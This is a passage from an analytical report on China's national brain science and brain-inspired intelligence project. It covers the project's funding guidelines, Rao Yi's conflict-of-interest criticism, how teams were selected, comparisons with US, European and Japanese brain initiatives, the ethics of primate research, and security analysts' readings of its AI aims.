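The labels are also imprecise. Direction 6, listed under cognition, covers depression, anxiety and addiction, and includes a search for drug targets. Direction 17 covers autism and other social disorders. Two directions in the intelligence wing develop devices for epilepsy and for rehabilitation after a stroke or head injury. If these four count as disease research, the disease wing grows from 7 directions to 11, while cognition shrinks to 20 and the intelligence wing to 8. Some overlap is to be expected, but a researcher could move a good deal of work from one part of the framework to another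 just by relabelling it.

The disease wing's two dementia studies are probably among the most expensive items. Direction 23 calls for a group of at least 6,000 patients at hospitals across the country. The minimum numbers for each condition are:

- 2,500 people with early Alzheimer's disease;
- 1,500 with mild cognitive impairment and signs of amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's;
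- 1,000 each with frontotemporal dementia, dementia with Lewy bodies and vascular dementia.

These minimums add up to 7,000. The 2020 draft had the same total of 6,000 but no minimum for vascular dementia, so the drafters apparently added those 1,000 patients later and forgot to change the total.

Direction 24 covers a study of people who do not yet have dementia. Researchers must recruit at least 20,000 participants, including 4,000 carriers of ApoE4 (a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's), 2,000 people with amyloid in the brain, and 1,000 people from families with an inherited form of the disease. Both studies must follow their participants for at least four years, lose no more than about 15% of them, and submit data and samples to a shared platform. The guideline exempts both from its usual limit of ten institutions per project.

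These are the large, standardised cohorts that the planners had wanted in 2016, but the schedule is a weakness. A five-year project that follows each person for four years has only about a year to recruit everyone. Four years is also a short time to find out which healthy people will develop dementia, and Poo had expected early-warning tests to need 10 to 15 years of data. The first grant could pay for a useful start, but the studies will need funding well beyond it to deliver what the planners wanted.

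### The separate AI project

China also funded AI outside the intelligence wing, through a national project for AI in general. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2021年度项目申报指南* (2021) ("2021 application guideline for the major project on new-generation AI") offered 534 million yuan for 21 tasks, about a sixth of the sum in the brain guideline for the same year.

The state expected others to pay much of the cost of the AI work. In 18 of the 21 tasks, covering hardware, software and applications, projects had to raise at least 2 yuan from other sources for each yuan of central government money, and for two farming tasks the minimum was 4 yuan. Only the three tasks in basic theory were exempt. If all the state money had been matched two to one, the total would have been about 1.6 billion yuan, still only half the amount of the brain call. The brain guideline has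 no such general requirement, which is reasonable because much of the programme is basic research, such as mapping a mouse's brain, that companies have little reason to fund.

This does not mean that China valued brain research more than AI. The brain call also paid for basic neuroscience and medicine, and companies were investing in AI themselves. The share of the brain budget that went to the intelligence wing is unknown, so funding for the two AI efforts can't be compared directly. The efforts overlapped, since both guidelines called for chips that compute in memory, with the same minimum efficiency. A team working on such chips could plausibly have applied to either programme.

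### Rao Yi's criticism

On 23 January 2022, within weeks of the first payments, Rao Yi attacked the project on social media. He was well placed to know how it worked, since he sat on its expert committee of about 20 people. According to Chen, he made four main complaints:

- The committee had too much power, and its members could steer large sums to their own institutes and people.
- Most of the money had gone to a few institutes.
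- Some project leaders were unqualified.
- Research on monkey brains received intensive support although it was less likely to lead to original discoveries.

Rao wanted the project postponed immediately. He said committee members avoided opposing one another's proposals, which were worth tens to hundreds of millions of yuan, so that their own would pass easily. He also told Science that all 11 designated centres had representatives on the committee, which Poo headed.

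Rao had interests of his own. He was president of Capital Medical University and, according to his Peking University profile, co-director from 2018 to 2026 of the Beijing brain institute, which had hoped for hundreds of millions from the project. These interests are a reason to check his claims but don't justify dismissing them. A Tsinghua University professor, who would not be named, told the South China Morning Post that Rao was right and that the problem extended to many projects under the science ministry.

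Poo told the newspaper that he would not respond to Rao. In an interview with the Shanghai Observer, which Chen quotes, he defended how the project distributed money. He said American and European programmes tended to support free exploration in small laboratories, while China's was mainly meant to meet social, economic and health needs. This required reorganised, coordinated teams, he said, and resources would inevitably concentrate in some fields.

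This defence is partly right, since a single laboratory cannot follow 20,000 people for four years or map a monkey's brain. But Poo was arguing about how large the teams should be, while Rao mainly objected to who picked them. A programme can fund a few big teams and still have outsiders choose them. Chen notes that Poo did not answer the charge that he had given a lot to his own institute. The defence also fits oddly with the framework, which puts basic research at the centre. More than half of the main projects planned in 2021 were in cognition, and many of them had little to do with any immediate social need.

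The *Neuron* paper had warned that cooperation on this scale would depend on how the participants shared duties and credit. The quarrel in 2022 was over an earlier step, choosing the teams. The leading scientists on the selection committee came from competing institutes, so they had an obvious conflict of interest.

### How the selection worked

The Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技部关于发布科技创新 2030 —“脑科学与类脑研究”重大项目 2021年度项目申报指南的通知* (2021) ("Notice on the release of the 2021 application guideline") sets out a stricter procedure for the open competition than Rao's account might suggest. The China National Center for Biotechnology Development, an agency of the ministry, received the applications. Experts first judged them on paper, and the best teams then defended their proposals before a panel. If a research direction attracted no more teams than it had places, the agency was to stop the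 process for that direction and reconsider it later. Experts who had drafted that year's guideline could not apply.

In December 2021 the ministry also published the names of reviewers in *科技创新 2030-“脑科学与类脑研究”重大项目 2021 年度项目第一批视频答辩评审专家名单* (2021) ("First list of experts for the video interviews"). The first panel judged four research directions close to the interests of Poo's institute, including the maps of connections in small animals and the human brain atlas. None of the panel's 17 members came from that institute. Most worked at provincial universities and hospitals or at institutes in other fields, and two were accountants. Such a panel has fewer conflicts of interest, but perhaps also less expertise in brain mapping.

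However, the rule requiring competition applied only to directions without a designated applicant. Rao's complaint, as quoted in Science, was about "targeted projects", those for which the planners had a recipient in mind. The open competition may have been reasonably fair while the money for designated centres went where committee members wanted. The dates also suggest a separate channel for funding. The ministry named its first interview panels in December, the same month Poo says funds began to flow, so either it then moved very quickly or the first payments went to work outside the open competition.

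The charge about monkeys is hard to assess for the same reason. Seven of the guideline's 44 main directions explicitly involve monkeys or other primates, which is not excessive given the plan's reliance on primates. But the most prominent monkey project, a map of connections in the macaque brain, is not among the 59 directions. The 2020 draft had listed it as a topic for young scientists. By September 2022, according to Science, a team under Qingming Luo, the president of Hainan University, was planning such a map as part of the project. Its funding may well have come through the designated centres. If so, the guideline understates the share of monkey research.

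A list of awards would settle much of this, but Science could not find one. Poo declined to provide the numbers, and Science could not get them by calling the ministry. Rao's claim that the money was concentrated in a few institutes is therefore plausible but unproven. The structure he criticised is easier to judge. If every designated centre had a representative on the committee, the arrangement was bad even if all 11 centres deserved their money. Lu, whose article is otherwise favourable to the project, also asked for nationwide consultation on its research directions and management, and for timely publication of its plans.

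### The 2026 call

By 2026 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic research, had taken over the project's calls for applications. Its notice of 6 March, *国家自然科学基金委员会关于发布“脑科学与类脑研究”国家科技重大专项 2026 年度项目申报指南的通知* (2026) ("Notice on the release of the 2026 application guideline"), includes a broader rule on conflicts of interest. In 2021 the rule barred only experts who had drafted that year's guideline. Someone who had helped write the overall implementation plan, which set the project's general priorities, could still apply. The 2026 rule bars both groups from leading or taking part in a project.

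This closes a gap but only partly answers Rao, because the rule applies to individuals and his complaint was about institutes. An expert can still write a direction to suit a colleague at the same institute, as long as the expert stays out of the colleague's project. Poo, who was born in 1948, was too old under either year's age limits to lead a main project in the open competition, so a ban on his own applications would have changed little. A stronger rule would also keep experts out of decisions that affect their employers. The drawback is that, in a fairly small field, the people who know the subject best tend to work at the institutes most likely to apply.

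The new call has at least 32 directions, most of which will support a single project. Teams are smaller than before, and in most directions a project can include at most eight institutions and ten leading researchers. Applications closed on 28 April 2026, and all projects must end by December 2030, which leaves the winners about four and a half years at most. The public notice gives no total budget, and applicants have to log in to a government system to read the research directions. The 2026 call is therefore less open than the 2021 one, whose public guideline included a budget figure and a full list of what it was meant to fund.

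## How does the project compare with the US BRAIN Initiative, and how was it received abroad?

The United States announced the BRAIN Initiative (Brain Research Through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies) in 2013. It set out to build better tools for recording and mapping neural activity, which laboratories could then apply to their own questions. The China Brain Project started from the question of how cognition works and from two intended uses, treating disease and building computers.

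In 2016, Poo told the Society for Neuroscience that the world's brain projects all had basically the same ultimate goals. He expected China's project to differ by relying on macaques and by applying existing knowledge immediately.

| | BRAIN Initiative | China Brain Project |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Tools for recording and mapping neural activity | The neural basis of cognition, with uses in medicine and computing |
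| Strength in brain mapping | Cell types, sorted by gene activity | Connections between neurons |
| Animals | Mice, and increasingly macaques and marmosets | Macaques above all, plus marmosets and mice |
| Route to application | Other researchers and companies use the tools | Disease and computing research within the project |
| Place of AI | Mainly a method for analysing data | One of the two wings |
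| Who runs it | Ten institutes and centres of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) | The science ministry with an expert committee; later the National Natural Science Foundation |
| Money | About $2.45 billion for fiscal years 2022–2026 | Reportedly $746 million for the first five-year period |

The two programmes are now more alike than they were in 2016. In *BRAIN 2.0*, Ngai (2022) announced three large American projects: an atlas of human brain cell types, a fine-scale map of the connections in a whole mammalian brain, and tools for reaching specific cell types. The NIH BRAIN Initiative expected the atlas work to cost $100 million a year for five years, two-thirds of the China Brain Project's average annual budget. The atlas is to cover macaques and marmosets as well as people. The Allen Institute's *Human and Mammalian Brain Atlas Release* presents the first part, on the basal ganglia,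 a group of structures deep in the brain.

Both countries therefore study monkeys, but they have concentrated on different kinds of data, both of which are needed for a circuit diagram. Hongkui Zeng, who directs the Allen Institute for Brain Science, said in Science's *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains* (2025) that the BRAIN Initiative had mostly done molecular studies and had only just begun pilot studies of anatomical mapping. For that reason, she considered the two countries' efforts "highly complementary".

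### Europe and Japan

Europe's Human Brain Project, which also began in 2013, is the foreign project most similar to the intelligence wing. It started as a plan to build a computer model of the human brain, and its leaders broadened it after critics called that goal unrealistic. By 2019 its 12 subprojects included neuromorphic computing and brain-inspired robotics, alongside experiments on mice and people (Amunts, Knoll and colleagues, 2019, *The Human Brain Project*). Europe therefore combined brain research and brain-inspired computing in one programme before China did.

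The European project ran into trouble early. It aimed for a realistic simulation of the brain, which needs detailed knowledge of the brain's circuits that nobody had. The Chinese planners made collecting that knowledge the centre of their project, which was the more sensible order. But they funded the intelligence wing at the same time, so its engineers also had to start without most of the circuit maps.

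Japan's Brain/MINDS project, begun in 2014, chose the marmoset, a smaller monkey than the macaque used in the Chinese project. Okano, Miyawaki and Kasai (2015) explain in *Brain/MINDS* that marmosets are easy to handle and breed efficiently, and that their smooth brains, which weigh about 8 grams, are easier to image and record from. Marmosets also live in close families and communicate by voice. But Okano and colleagues ruled out mapping every synapse in the marmoset brain within a limited period, and a macaque's brain has roughly ten times as many cells. The Chinese planners accepted a much larger mapping task in order to study an animal closer to humans.

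### Money and control

Congress has funded the BRAIN Initiative through the regular budgets of the NIH institutes and through the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that fixed extra payments in advance. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* and, for 2026, from The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill* (2026).

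| Fiscal year | Regular budget | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

The BRAIN Initiative had awarded $2.4 billion by the end of 2021, before the China Brain Project had spent much. In 2022, Science put the two "in the same league", assuming that later five-year plans would bring the Chinese project more money. For the years in the table, the American programme received more than three times the Chinese project's reported first budget. Research costs less in China, so the difference in what the money could buy is probably smaller.

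In 2023 Congress cut the BRAIN Initiative's regular budget by half, but the Cures Act payment peaked at the same time, so the cut wasn't apparent for a year. The Cures Act payments end after fiscal 2026. Without a replacement, the 2027 budget would be about $234 million, 45% less than in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* (2026), 150 organisations asked for $468 million, which would restore the regular budget to its 2022 level. The House bill for 2027 contains no direct Cures Act funding, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Summary*.

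NIH can award fewer grants even if its budget grows, because it now pays for several years of some grants upfront, which leaves less money for new ones. The Transmitter reports that this contributed to a 37% fall in the number of neuroscience grants in 2025.

Poo defended how China distributed its money by contrasting small Western laboratories with China's coordinated teams. The contrast was fair for the early BRAIN Initiative, which Okano and colleagues also saw as close to traditional investigator-led research. It fits the cell atlas less well, because that project has only 11 grants, averaging about $45 million (roughly 300 million yuan) each over five years. The main projects in China's 2021 call averaged about 51 million yuan.

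A newer American scheme, the Integrated BRAIN Circuits Program, offers teams of three to six investigators around $1 million a year and requires close coordination. The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026) reports that applicants had 38 days to apply, compared with 53 for the Chinese call of March 2026.

The United States has also moved towards big teams, but NIH still lists its grants in a public database, so team size doesn't explain China's secrecy about who gets the money. The American weakness is that Congress can halve a programme's regular budget in a single year. China's project is planned to run until 2030, which should make long studies easier to plan, though almost six years passed between its political approval and the first money.

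### From mouse to macaque

China's main tool for mapping connections is fluorescence micro-optical sectioning tomography, or fMOST, which a group led by Qingming Luo refined and automated. The method cuts a block of mouse brain into ribbons a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and images them. A computer then stacks the images and traces each glowing neuron through them. Zeng told Science that fMOST had provided a "foundational data set" for identifying the cell types of the mouse brain.

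In 2022 Luo's team planned to do the same for the macaque as part of the China Brain Project. A macaque's brain is 200 times bigger than a mouse's, so at the same resolution, a machine that took three days to image a mouse brain would need 600 days, and there would be 200 times as much data to trace.

By August 2025 a collaboration led by Poo's centre had traced the projections of more than 2,200 macaque neurons, according to China Daily's *Breakthrough could aid brain disease diagnosis, treatment* (2025). The team also divided the macaque claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex, into four zones with different connections. The results are useful, but 2,200 neurons is a tiny sample of a brain with about 13 billion cells, including non-neuronal ones. China Daily did not report how much of this work, if any, the China Brain Project paid for.

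The best-known monkeys associated with the plan were created too early for the China Brain Project to have funded them. Poo's institute announced the five cloned macaques in 2019, almost three years before the project's funding began. They lacked a gene needed for the body's daily clock, slept badly, and showed signs of anxiety and depression. The researchers cloned them from one edited monkey, so all five carried the same change, without the mix of edited and unedited cells that had been a problem in earlier work. The team used 325 embryos and 65 surrogate mothers to produce them.

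The International Center for Primate Brain Research in Shanghai gets its funding from the city and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, not from the China Brain Project. Poo, who leads the centre with the neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis, wants to share his animal models there with foreign researchers, who have to travel to the animals because major airlines no longer carry monkeys as cargo.

The largest plan is the International Consortium for Primate Brain Mapping, launched in Shanghai on 20 September 2025 with Poo as chair. It aims to map the cell types, gene activity and connections of marmoset, macaque and human brains over 25 years. *From the brain cell atlas to precision neurology*, a 2026 review, lists the founders as the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Hainan University and BGI, a sequencing technology company. At its launch, the consortium had nine member institutions in seven countries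 and more than 100 individual members.

Shanghai and the central government had promised money but were still negotiating the amounts. *Science* did not name the China Brain Project as a funder. The consortium's 25-year timeline also fit Poo, Xu and Tan's 2016 estimate for a monkey brain map much better than the project's 15-year timeline did.

### The ethical objection

Monkeys can suffer in experiments they cannot consent to. In disease models, researchers often intend some of the suffering, since a monkey without symptoms would be of little use for studying depression. Cloning also uses dozens of surrogates in addition to the experimental animals. Another worry is that research will move to wherever the rules are loosest. Logothetis moved most of his team to Shanghai after animal rights activists targeted his laboratory in Germany, and Science reported that Chinese project leaders hoped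 the near absence of such activism would attract others.

Scientists reply that monkey research has no substitute. Miller and Tsao, in The Transmitter's *Without monkeys, neuroscience has no future*, argue that brain implants which let paralysed people control robotic limbs depended on decades of monkey research. They wrote in response to American plans to scale back animal experiments, and warned that China had 23 government-backed monkey facilities, while the United States had 7 national centres. Their example is strong evidence for recording from monkeys' brains, but it gives less support to gene-edited disease models, which are newer and have yet to show comparable benefits for patients.

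Ji Dai, a neuroscientist in Shenzhen, told Science that Chinese researchers try to "replace, reduce, and refine" animal experiments, which means using other methods where they can, using fewer animals, and causing less pain. He added that Chinese policy was getting stricter. Each experiment might well use fewer monkeys, but the total number was set to grow. Poo thought one breeding and research centre in Hainan might hold 20,000 monkeys within a decade, about as many as all seven American centres combined.

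Poo has promised that the new consortium will meet or exceed the ethical standards of every member country. Taken literally, this would bind Chinese laboratories to the strictest member's rules and remove the advantage that Science attributes to them, which is fewer regulatory barriers to invasive work on living monkeys. The promise will mean little unless someone outside the laboratories can check whether they comply.

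### Foreign scientists: a complement, and perhaps a partner

Robert Desimone, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works with Chinese colleagues, thought it was "great" that China was building on its strengths. He thought its focus on treatments and basic primate research complemented the American emphasis on tools and the European project. Ngai, who directed the BRAIN Initiative, said the macaque map would complement his mapping programmes, and he and Poo were discussing cooperation.

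In these comments to Science in 2022, both men were judging the plan's direction. They could say little about how well China was carrying it out, because there was no public list of awards.

Desimone also saw little effect of political tension on joint work in the life sciences, though he said he could not predict the future. By 2025, tensions with China had deterred American institutions from joining the primate consortium, and NIH had made it harder to work with foreign laboratories. Zeng attended the launch, but her institute could not collaborate directly. Some American scientists joined as individuals. The scientific case for dividing the work had become stronger since 2022, but doing so had become less feasible.

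### Security analysts: part of an AI strategy

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) read the project very differently. In *China AI-Brain Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2020) argue that since 2016 China has tried to "merge" artificial and human intelligence as a major part of its AI programme. Their evidence includes government documents, a survey of scientists and a close reading of 12 papers, six of them from 2016.

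In one of those papers, published in January 2016, Tieniu Tan and two colleagues wrote that brain-inspired research should "eventually reach and go beyond human-level intelligence", which is strong evidence of ambition. Tan later co-wrote the *Neuron* paper, which also calls for a more general AI. Hannas and colleagues were right to take this goal seriously, but they found no sign of an imminent breakthrough. They also quote the neuroscientist Christof Koch's view that an earlier brain-mapping project of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had produced "only modest new scientific insights".

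However, they overstate the place of AI in the *Neuron* paper. They say it gives the combination of AI and brain science a "paramount role" in the project, but the project's centre is basic neuroscience, and AI shares second place with disease, which their summary leaves out. They present building general AI as the project's ultimate aim, though the paper describes it as the aim of one wing. The paper also calls for recording patterns of neural activity to understand circuits, and they turn this into a point about AI by adding that it is the "spiking" component missing from earlier machine learning.

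Another problem is that Hannas and colleagues chose papers on brain-inspired AI, brain mapping and brain-computer interfaces. These papers can show what researchers in those fields wanted, but not how much of the national project was devoted to AI. In the 2021 call, the intelligence wing had only 10 of the 53 main projects.

A year later, Hannas and Chang (2021) made a better argument in *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, based on the state's own plans. China had named brain science a research priority in 2006, long before AI had similar status, and the major projects in the 2016 science plan included brain research but not AI. This suggests brain research was an important official route to AI in 2016. The argument fits later years less well, because by 2021 the government also had a separate national AI project with its own funding.

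Researchers outside China were also interested in brain-inspired AI. The 2020 report quotes Andreas Tolias of Baylor College of Medicine in Texas, whose "ultimate goal" was to use principles from cortical circuits to build the next generation of artificial networks.

CSET later looked beyond the China Brain Project. For *China’s Cognitive AI Research*, its analysts searched for papers on problems that brain-inspired methods might solve, had experts assess them, and concluded that China was working towards general AI. Newsweek reported the findings under a much stronger headline, *China Aims To Replicate Human Brain in Bid To Dominate Global AI* (2023). This kind of search can confirm that such research exists, but not that it is China's main route to AI.

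More recent reports treat brain-inspired AI as one option among several. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* describes a state-led plan that funds both language models and alternatives to them, and warns that Western developers may have little to fall back on if language models disappoint. So far, language models have advanced much faster than the report allowed for. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) acknowledges that large models still receive a significant share of China's AI investment. It is unclear how much goes to the alternatives, and Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that nobody knows the exact spending figures.
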